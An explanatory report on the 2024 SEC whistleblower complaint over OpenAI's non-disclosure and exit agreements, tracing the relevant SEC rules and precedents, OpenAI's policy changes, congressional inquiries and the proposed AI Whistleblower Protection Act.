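# What followed Stephen Kohn's 2024 SEC complaint against OpenAI

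## What the complaint alleged and the law behind it

In June 2024 the American lawyer Stephen Kohn filed a complaint against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces investor protection laws. Acting for one or more clients who remain anonymous, he alleged that OpenAI's employment and exit agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting possible violations to regulators. In May 2024 OpenAI had begun to drop non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticize the company even with public facts, from its exit contracts.

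Kohn is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that represents whistleblowers. He also founded an advocacy group and chairs its board, according to the National Whistleblower Center's biographical page *Stephen M. Kohn*. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, he credited his firm with the first successful SEC case, in 2015, against a restrictive non-disclosure agreement (NDA, a contract that forbids sharing specified information). He relied on that case in his argument against OpenAI.

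### How the SEC's whistleblower program works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. The program offered insiders confidentiality, money and protection from retaliation by their employers to encourage them to bring the SEC evidence it could not easily find itself.

Under the U.S. Code, a whistleblower is an individual or group of individuals who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Whistleblowers can claim an award anonymously if a lawyer represents them, but they must reveal their identity before the SEC pays. SEC staff may not disclose anything that could reasonably identify a whistleblower, unless the law requires them to show it to a defendant in a public proceeding. They may, however, share the information with the Justice Department and certain other authorities.

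The SEC pays a whistleblower only if the tip leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. It must then pay the whistleblower, or several whistleblowers together, between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. It chooses the percentage by weighing how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower and the lawyer helped. The information must be "original", which means that it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC did not already have it from someone else.

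The law also forbids an employer to fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for giving the SEC information. A whistleblower who suffers any of this can sue in federal court, and one who wins gets the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Because Congress defined a whistleblower as someone who informs the SEC, an employee who complains only to a manager or a reporter does not have this protection. A contract that keeps employees from going to the SEC can therefore also leave them without this protection against retaliation.

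The SEC program covers only securities violations. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, concedes in *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* that there is "no AI-specific whistleblower law", and it points AI workers to the SEC and to the similar program for commodities and derivatives markets. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has no claim under the SEC program unless there is also a securities violation, such as a false statement to investors about the danger.

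Awards and protection do little for someone whose contract forbids reporting to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17(a), in force since August 2011, addresses this problem. The rule, published in the eCFR under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, provides that "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation. Prohibited actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communication. The rule exempts certain agreements that protect information obtained through a lawyer's representation of a client.

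### Private companies and unenforced contracts

The rule applies to any "person" and does not mention stock exchanges, so it is not limited to companies with publicly traded shares. OpenAI had none in 2024, but private companies also sell securities to investors and can deceive them.

The SEC has used it that way. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, over separation agreements that required certain departing employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards. Monolith paid $225,000. Jason Burt, who directed the SEC's Denver office, warned that "both private and public companies" must not use separation agreements to discourage employees from talking to the agency.

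Securities lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone, and in the title he questions whether the agency's authority extends that far. This doubt is weaker for a company with investors and employee shareholders than for a person with no connection to the securities markets.

OpenAI could also argue that it never used the clauses against anyone who went to the SEC, but a 2015 case that Kohn's firm claims as its own suggests that this defense would not be enough. In that case, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.*, investigators at KBR, a Houston company, had witnesses sign a form at the start of interviews in internal investigations. Witnesses agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject without permission from the company's law department, and the form warned that they could be fired for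 unauthorized disclosure. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had kept from contacting the agency, and no instance of KBR enforcing it. The agency still found a violation because the language itself impeded communication.

If the rule required proof of enforcement, it would miss the contracts that were most effective at silencing employees, because an employee who reads a threat of dismissal and decides to stay quiet leaves no evidence for an investigator to find.

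KBR had used the form since before the rule existed, and it amended the text to tell employees that they could report to any government agency without asking the law department or informing the company. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact US employees who had signed the old form. The SEC still fined it $130,000. In his letter to the agency, Kohn drew the parallel to OpenAI, arguing that a company that fixes its contracts may still be held responsible for the old ones.

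The KBR and Monolith cases are good evidence of how the SEC reads its own rule, but they have limits as precedents. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC noted in the KBR order that its findings bind no one else. A company that refused to settle could still challenge the SEC's reading in court.

### From the complaint to the leaked letter

On July 1, 2024, some weeks after filing the complaint, Kohn's firm sent a seven-page follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, and urged the commissioners to approve an investigation at once. The confidential letter became public on July 13, when The Washington Post reported on it.

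Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release of the same day, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), attributes the Post's copy to an unnamed "Congressional source." The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then gave the letter to other news organizations, including the Associated Press, and told the AP that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it. ABC News ran the AP's story as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

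Reporters quoted and published the July 1 letter, despite the wording of the firm's headline. The complaint and its exhibits, which include the agreements, remain confidential. The firm said it was withholding the complaint's details and the identity of its client or clients to protect the integrity of the investigation. Headlines used the plural "whistleblowers", but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) noted that the letter refers only to "one or more", so there may be a single client. Kohn described the client or clients as current or former employees.

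Kohn released his own statement on July 13. He called the agreements "clear violations of the Dodd Frank Act" and added that they potentially violated federal obstruction of justice laws. He said the complaint asked for a federal investigation of the NDAs and of any "underlying issues or misconduct" that the NDAs may have frightened employees out of disclosing. In a letter to OpenAI that August, Grassley (2024) likewise described the restrictive NDAs as one allegation among others, but the others are not public.

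Much of the statement concerned AI safety, and Kohn argued that the government could not police the technology without information from insiders. "You cannot build safe AGI in the dark," he wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of work. His argument is a reason for the SEC to hurry, but whether OpenAI broke Rule 21F-17(a) depends on the wording of its contracts, not the safety of its models.

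### The four alleged violations

In the July 1 letter, Kohn alleged four kinds of violation and said his client's documents proved them. Without the exhibits, outside readers cannot compare his descriptions with the clauses he gave the SEC.

Kohn alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosing securities violations to the SEC. Telling the SEC that a company has misled its investors is disparaging, so a clause without such an exception forbids it, whether or not the company had regulators in mind when it drafted the clause.

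The complaint also alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities. Of the allegations, this one is closest to the KBR case. Such a clause lets the company refuse. Even a company that always agreed would learn from the request who was about to report it, which defeats the anonymity that Congress promised. Aaron Nicodemus of the trade publication Compliance Week reported a related claim from the letter, that OpenAI's agreements required staff to tell the company about their communications with government regulators.

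Kohn also objected to terms that made the agreements themselves confidential. If a clause is unlawful, the contract is the evidence, but an employee who must keep the contract secret cannot safely show it to the SEC or even to a lawyer.

The last of the four allegations concerned award waivers, terms by which employees gave up money that a government agency might pay them for a tip. Although a person who signs such a waiver can still report, the SEC found a violation in Monolith's contracts because the awards exist to persuade people to accept the risks of reporting. According to the National Law Review, those contracts preserved former employees' right to take part in government investigations and withheld only the right to recover money from them.

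If Kohn described the clauses accurately, these two settlements most strongly support the allegations about consent and awards. The non-disparagement allegation depends more on the rest of the contract, because a sentence elsewhere preserving the right to speak to regulators could change what the clause means.

OpenAI made a similar argument publicly, but pointed to a policy outside the contracts. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", meaning reports that an employer can't legally punish an employee for making. She added that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers. Whether a policy can cure a contract that contradicts it is disputed. In KBR the SEC looked at what the person signing the form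 would read in it, and an employee with a restrictive contract might reasonably assume that the contract overrides the policy.

Kohn was more tentative about obstruction of justice, with good reason. The July 1 letter cites a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that makes it a crime to knowingly harm a person, for instance by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. A restrictive contract clause does not by itself prove that anyone intended to retaliate or that anyone had already given such information. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) summarizes a fact sheet from Kohn's firm that also names the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected crime.

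### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

Kohn asked first for an investigation of what he called OpenAI's "prior NDAs", and for a review of the corrections that the company appeared to be making. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) remarked that it was not immediately clear whether the agreements were still in effect. For Kohn's purposes that mattered little, since he wanted OpenAI to cure every improper agreement it had ever used. He asked the SEC to:

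- make OpenAI produce every contract containing an NDA for inspection, including employment, severance and investor agreements;
- make OpenAI notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC;
- fine OpenAI for each improper agreement;
- direct OpenAI to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past conduct had created.

The request also covers investor agreements, so it extends beyond the workforce. Rule 21F-17(a) protects any individual, and an investor bound to silence is as useful a witness as an engineer. Shah wrote in the Reuters report *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* that the whistleblowers wanted a fine for each agreement to the extent the SEC thought appropriate.

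Some of this is routine. KBR paid a penalty and agreed to contact people who had signed its form, and Monolith notified its former employees before it settled. But the SEC did not order KBR to do anything like repair its culture, and it set the fine as a single sum, with no count of the forms witnesses had signed.

The size of any fine would also matter to the client. A penalty the size of KBR's or Monolith's would be well below the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award, so on its own it would earn a whistleblower nothing. The $18 million that a JPMorgan Chase unit agreed to pay in January 2024, in a case Kohn cited in the letter, would be well above the threshold.

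## OpenAI's changes to its exit agreements and disclosure policy

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, some weeks before Kohn filed the complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused that change. The change followed two reports by the news site Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), the first report, published on May 17, described an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

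OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay in equity, according to Vox. Because the company was private, they could sell this equity only in sales that OpenAI arranged, known as tender offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, said publicly that by not signing the exit agreement he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled anyone's units, he lost nothing, but he believed he would when he chose not to sign.

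### Apology, signatures and memo

After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. Asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On May 18, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologized and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

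On May 22 Vox published documents that complicated Sam Altman's account. He had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for employees' equity on April 10, 2023. Under those papers, former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release (an exit contract giving up legal claims against the company) within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who took part in tender offers. A 2024 separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, then general counsel and later chief strategy officer, stated the 60-day condition plainly.

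The signatures are weaker evidence against Altman than against Kwon, because a chief executive may sign long corporate papers without reading every clause, whereas Kwon signed a short letter that spelled out the condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, so by his account people at OpenAI knew of the problem weeks before Vox reported it. Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff at a regular meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

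Some former staff never accepted Altman's explanation. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a federal court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practices and how involved he was. The declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and no court had ruled on his accusation.

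On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-solicitation terms, or non-disparagement terms except where the provision "was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

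Outsiders could not easily tell which former employees were still bound by non-disparagement clauses. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) pointed out that the confidentiality terms covered the clause itself, and it invited former employees who were free of it to say so publicly, so that silence would suggest someone was still bound.

OpenAI could also keep its promise about vested units and still put pressure on people who would not sign. After one former employee hired a lawyer and refused the first set of papers, OpenAI sent him a second set, which warned that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. Units that an employee keeps but cannot sell are worth little until another chance to sell comes along. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it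 did not expect this to change. That statement covers people who join competitors, but it does not clearly cover people who refuse to sign.

### The leaked general release

The non-disparagement allegation depends on whether another sentence in the contract preserves the right to speak to regulators. One of the leaked contracts, a general release that OpenAI (2024) drew up for departing staff, contains such a sentence in paragraph 5. It also contains clauses that resemble those described in each of Kohn's four allegations.

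Employees who signed kept their vested units and received nothing new. The offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee was told that not signing "could impact your equity."

Paragraph 14 forbids disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Kohn alleged that OpenAI's clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. This clause has a vague exception that lets employees exercise "protected rights" that no contract can waive, and obey the law or a valid order from a court or agency. The only protected right it names is workers' right to act together under federal labor law. An engineer with a week to decide whether to sign might not know that informing the SEC is also a protected right.

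The employee must also give OpenAI's human resources department prompt written notice of any such order. Compliance Week had reported a broader claim from the July 1 letter, that staff had to tell the company about their communications with regulators. Paragraph 14 doesn't require notice of a voluntary tip, because a tip involves no order. But a former employee would still have to notify OpenAI if the SEC ordered them to testify.

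Another sentence in the paragraph forbids the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships, including those with investors. Read broadly, it could bar the employee from warning investors that OpenAI had misled them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stops people from taking the company's business relationships. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had read the sentence broadly, but an update to the post acknowledged that Hilton might be right.

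Under paragraph 12, employees may not disclose proprietary information, "or anything relating to it", without written consent from the chief operating officer. The definition is broad enough to include policies, staffing, practices and contract provisions. The paragraph makes no exception for government agencies, which makes it similar to what Kohn alleged about prior consent. Legal Dive noted that the SEC had fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million in 2023 over a confidentiality duty that lacked an exception for SEC whistleblowers. Paragraph 13 requires employees to return all company documents and keep no copies, so anyone who wanted to report something after leaving might have to rely on memory alone.

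Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the terms of the release "completely confidential". The employee may show them to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, so this contract does not prevent anyone from getting legal advice. The SEC is not on that list. The paragraph also allows disclosure that the law requires and the exercise of protected rights.

Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved that an employee had broken the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, it could recover whatever the employee had received under the release, including equity, as well as its legal fees. This allowed a clawback (the company's cancelling or taking back of vested equity) as a penalty for speech. It applied to people who had signed the release, while the 60-day rule threatened those who had not.

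Paragraph 5 of the agreement is the best evidence for OpenAI. It provides that "Nothing herein" stops the employee from filing charges with, "giving information to", or fully taking part in an investigation by any state or federal agency. It names two labor agencies only as examples, so it includes the SEC. It limits the whole agreement, including the clauses on consent, secrecy and disparagement. OpenAI could therefore fairly argue that it never forbade anyone to go to the SEC. This argument is stronger than OpenAI's appeal to a separate policy, because the words appear in the contract that the employee signs.

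The protection has two weak points. First, the words "Nothing herein" may not apply to the confidentiality agreement that staff signed when they joined, because paragraph 12 keeps that agreement "in full force and effect" and unaffected by the release. Whether an employee could take company information to the SEC would then depend on the earlier agreement's wording. Second, the sentence on agencies comes at the end of a paragraph about giving up lawsuits, seven paragraphs before the consent rule, with no cross-reference between the two.

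Paragraph 5 also requires the employee to give up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims "on Employee's behalf". This is arguably a waiver of SEC whistleblower awards, but the point is open to dispute. The SEC brings cases in its own name and pays awards itself, so a careful lawyer could argue that an award is not a recovery on the employee's behalf. Paragraph 20 supports that reading, since its waiver covers only recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. But a departing employee could easily read the broader wording of paragraph 5 as giving up an award, and the SEC had already penalized Monolith for contracts that allowed employees to report but made them waive any award.

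The leaked release may not be among the exhibits Kohn filed. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), the July 1 letter concerned employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Kohn told the newspaper that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws and with "severe sanctions". Neither threat appears in the release, so he probably had at least one other document in mind. Paragraph 5 therefore weakens the allegations about the release, but it cannot refute them for contracts that only the SEC and the parties have seen.

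### What the May memo left open

Of the four allegations, the May memo fully addressed only the first. OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement terms, which made the missing SEC exception irrelevant for everyone except those with mutual agreements. It also promised not to cancel vested units, which removed the most frightening penalty for breaking the other terms.

The other terms stayed in place, as far as the published passages show. OpenAI did not tell former employees that they could disclose proprietary information to an agency without consent, show the agreement to the SEC, or accept an award. Someone who had signed the release and received the memo could criticize the company in public, but might still have believed that they needed the chief operating officer's permission to give the SEC an internal document.

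OpenAI's later statements were mostly about disparagement too. In July, Hannah Wong responded to the complaint by citing the removal of non-disparagement terms and saying generally that company policy protected lawful disclosures. On August 1, after Senator Grassley wrote to Altman, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post that the policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She added that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees" in May and had since updated its documents.

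Her word "all" was too broad, because a day earlier, in a letter to five senators, Kwon had kept the exception for mutual agreements, as a syndicated report carried by NDTV shows. Altman's August 1 post went further than the memo in one respect. In May, OpenAI had promised not to use its power to cancel vested equity. Altman now wrote that the company had voided the provisions that gave it this power, which he said it had never used. Voiding them is a stronger commitment, because a company can break a promise more easily than it can regain a right it has given up.

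Neither mentioned consent or awards. The updated documents might settle both points, but Grassley's office had not received the past and current agreements it had requested from OpenAI when the Post published its story.

### The Raising Concerns Policy

The policy that Wong cited in July 2024 was not public then. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out how staff may report problems inside the company and to government agencies. OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish such a policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies.

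OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour channel for anonymous internal reports, in April 2024, before both the Vox reports and the complaint.

The three-page October version was still the public version in November 2025, when OpenAI cited it in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). A 13-page revision followed on January 12, 2026, and was still on OpenAI's website in July 2026. The table compares the two versions (OpenAI, 2024; OpenAI, 2026).

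| Subject | October 2024 | January 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to agencies | OpenAI "does not prohibit anyone" from reporting to the SEC or any other agency, or from giving it documents | Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority"; the list now includes Congress and California's attorney general |
| Prior notice or consent | Not mentioned | No need to notify OpenAI in advance; consent not mentioned separately |
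| Whistleblower awards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Retaliation | Banned, without a definition | Banned and defined, with subtle forms such as isolating a person; the ban expressly covers reports to outside authorities |
| Press and public | "Leaks" listed among security concerns | "Media leaks" listed as misconduct; an appendix for the European Union describes limited legal protection for public disclosure |

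The sentence on advance notice is the clearest answer OpenAI has published to the allegation about consent, since a person who need not tell the company about a report can hardly need its permission to make one. OpenAI published the sentence eighteen months after the July 1 letter, and the complaint is only one possible influence on it. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leadership a critique of the 2024 policy, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. The new text also cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has its own rules on whistleblowing.

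The revision is less explicit about documents than the version it replaced. In 2024 OpenAI explicitly acknowledged that staff could "provide documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 section on external reports mentions only reporting concerns, and another passage treats taking documents outside OpenAI's systems as theft "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to give the SEC a contract or internal memo now has to work out what the law protects.

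The policy also offers little to the people who signed the old releases. It applies to OpenAI personnel, defined as employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to the company. It mentions former employees only in the appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it. However, on the web page announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) recognizes that current and former staff have a right to make protected disclosures despite their confidentiality agreements. Those agreements otherwise still forbid them from revealing trade secrets.

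AIWI judged the 2026 version the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company and found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI's main remaining objection was that a company policy does not by itself give employees enforceable rights. Because American employment contracts also commonly preserve the employer's freedom to dismiss, someone who suffered retaliation might have to rely on a statute.

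OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to report internally first, but an employee who informs only the company has no protection under the Dodd-Frank Act. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure would also be high if most people reported to their employer first, so it does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting.

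Reports to anyone other than the company or a public authority remain the least protected. The policy treats an unauthorized disclosure to a third party as misconduct, even though the May 2024 release left former employees free to criticize OpenAI in public. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while they said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

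## Questions and legislation from Congress

Congress reacted quickly after The Washington Post published the July 1 letter. Senator Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records within six days, and by August 8, 2024, eight lawmakers had written to Sam Altman in three letters. They asked for information without issuing subpoenas, so OpenAI could decide which questions to answer.

### The letter from five senators

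On July 22, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King, sent Altman 12 questions and gave him until August 13 to reply. Their letter mostly concerned safety testing, computing power and cybersecurity (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited five press reports as their reason for writing, including the Post's story about the complaint. For their question about non-disparagement, however, they cited Vox's May report on the exit documents. They could have asked nearly all of their questions without the complaint.

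The senators wanted Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. Jason Kwon replied on July 31 that it would not, except where the agreement was mutual, according to NDTV. OpenAI had made the same exception in its May memo, so the reply did not release anyone else from these agreements.

The senators also asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions that could penalize employees for raising concerns publicly. They gave the example of OpenAI's power to prevent employees from selling their equity in tender offers. OpenAI had threatened to use this power against a former employee when he refused to sign his exit papers.

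Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that its messages to staff in May and July had confirmed it would not do so, regardless of what people had or had not signed. But he did not say whether people could sell their equity, which the senators had asked. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, complained that OpenAI had repeated an old promise and left the question about share sales unanswered. He acknowledged that the company had said something internally about including former employees in tender offers, but he thought this left room for doubt. The omission puzzled him, because OpenAI had little to gain from excluding people and could easily have reassured them. His criticism is fair, because former employees who want to speak out still cannot be sure they will be able to take part in the next sale.

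The senators also asked how staff could report problems and whether OpenAI itself followed the strict policies against retaliation that it requires its suppliers to adopt. Kwon pointed to the Integrity Line and to the employee handbook, which he said banned retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency.

Kohn told the Post that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to cure the chilling effect on employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI was doing "to make OpenAI an organization that welcomes oversight". He called congressional oversight "badly needed" and wanted lawmakers to go further. Kwon had not yet replied, so Kohn was judging only the senators' questions.

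### Grassley's questions about reports to the government

Grassley's letter of August 1 kept closer to the subject of the complaint. He cited the July 1 letter at the outset. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on July 19 and again on July 29. Grassley now set a deadline of August 15 for answers to three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
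- How many requests had OpenAI received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities? He asked for the records of each request, including whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure.
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

The revised agreements would show whether OpenAI had dealt with the consent rule, the secrecy of the contracts and the award waivers, none of which it had mentioned in its May memo. The records of requests would directly test Kohn's allegation about consent. A single refusal would be damaging evidence against the company, but a lack of requests would prove much less, since employees might have been afraid to ask.

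OpenAI's public statements that day addressed only the first question, and only in general terms. When the Post reported on the letter, Grassley's office still did not have the agreements his staff had requested. The new deadline was still two weeks away, so this shows that OpenAI had been slow to respond to the staff's requests, but not that it ignored the letter. Grassley signed the letter as the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee while Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could not compel OpenAI to produce anything on his own. In a 2025 press release, his office recalled the letter and the concerns he had raised, but did not mention any answer.

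### Which document governs?

On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a letter with a longer list of questions and requested answers by August 22. They quoted all four of Kohn's allegations and asked which document governed if the employee handbook conflicted with an employment agreement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

OpenAI said publicly in its defense that its policy let staff go to regulators. That defense depended on whether an employee's contract overrides the handbook. If it does, the policy does little for an employee whose contract contains no exception for the SEC.

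Warren and Trahan also requested every version of the handbook used since January 2022. Those copies would show when OpenAI first told staff that they could report to government agencies, and whether it did so before the complaint. They asked for the updated contracts and the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many of these had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it.

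In summarizing Kwon's letter, the two lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. They left out his exception for mutual agreements and did not ask about it.

OpenAI partly answered the question about conflicting documents 17 months later, when it announced its revised Raising Concerns Policy. Its statement there about protected disclosures implies that the right to report overrides a confidentiality agreement, but does not settle whether someone who signed an award waiver could still collect an award.

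Warren and Trahan said they wanted the information to judge whether Congress needed to intervene. Much of their letter concerned a separate issue, Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. But they also doubted that existing law protected employees who warned about risks specific to AI, and Grassley took up that problem in a bill the following year.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

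Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in the Senate, including Schatz, who had led the July 2024 letter. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

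The bill would protect current and former employees who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect those who report that a company has failed to respond adequately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Protected reports would include warnings about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's technology. Employees would have to prove only that they reasonably believed what they reported, not that it was true.

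The bill's largest change would be to protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, and an employee fired for telling a government agency about it might have no remedy under current law but could sue under the bill.

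The bill would protect employees who take their concerns to federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress. Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, it would also protect those who report only to a supervisor or the company's own compliance staff.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay, compensation for other losses and legal fees. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* says that employees would have at least three years to file and describes double back pay as a substitute for punitive damages, which the bill does not offer.

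These rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract", and a company could not force the dispute into private arbitration. Bullock and Arnold consider this ban important because OpenAI's promises in 2024 did not change the law. OpenAI gave up its own most controversial terms, but any other AI company could still ask departing staff to sign similar ones. They think a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could silence people who would have won.

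### What the bill leaves out

The ban on waivers would only make a restrictive contract unenforceable against a whistleblower, whereas Rule 21F-17(a) makes the contract itself a violation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this helps only people who have already spoken, not a researcher still deciding whether to take the risk. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

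The bill also might not prevent companies from threatening to claw back vested equity, the threat that made OpenAI's exit papers so effective. Sayidali and colleagues say a court might treat a clawback as retaliation, or might consider the value of shares in a private company too speculative to compensate. They propose adding a sentence that expressly names clawbacks as retaliation. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, but the ambiguity matters to any employee paid mostly in equity.

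The bill would not pay awards or protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably also exclude fears about highly speculative future harms. They see a reason for these limits, since a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. The bill also would not protect unpaid outside researchers who test AI models, even though companies rely on their work.

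California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) offers narrower protection. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

### How far the bill comes from the OpenAI dispute

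Kohn welcomed the bill on behalf of the National Whistleblower Center, calling it "a turning point in guaranteeing transparency and accountability over AI companies". His firm lists the SEC complaint among the events that sparked the bill. The firm has an interest in presenting the complaint as important, and other accounts give it a smaller role or none.

Bullock and Arnold trace the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers in May 2024 and to an open letter of June 4, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct. The bill addresses that objection by protecting reports of lawful dangers. Kohn's complaint, which Bullock and Arnold do not mention, concerned violations of an existing rule, so it is a less likely source for this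 protection. When Coons's office announced the bill, it criticized AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs without naming OpenAI.

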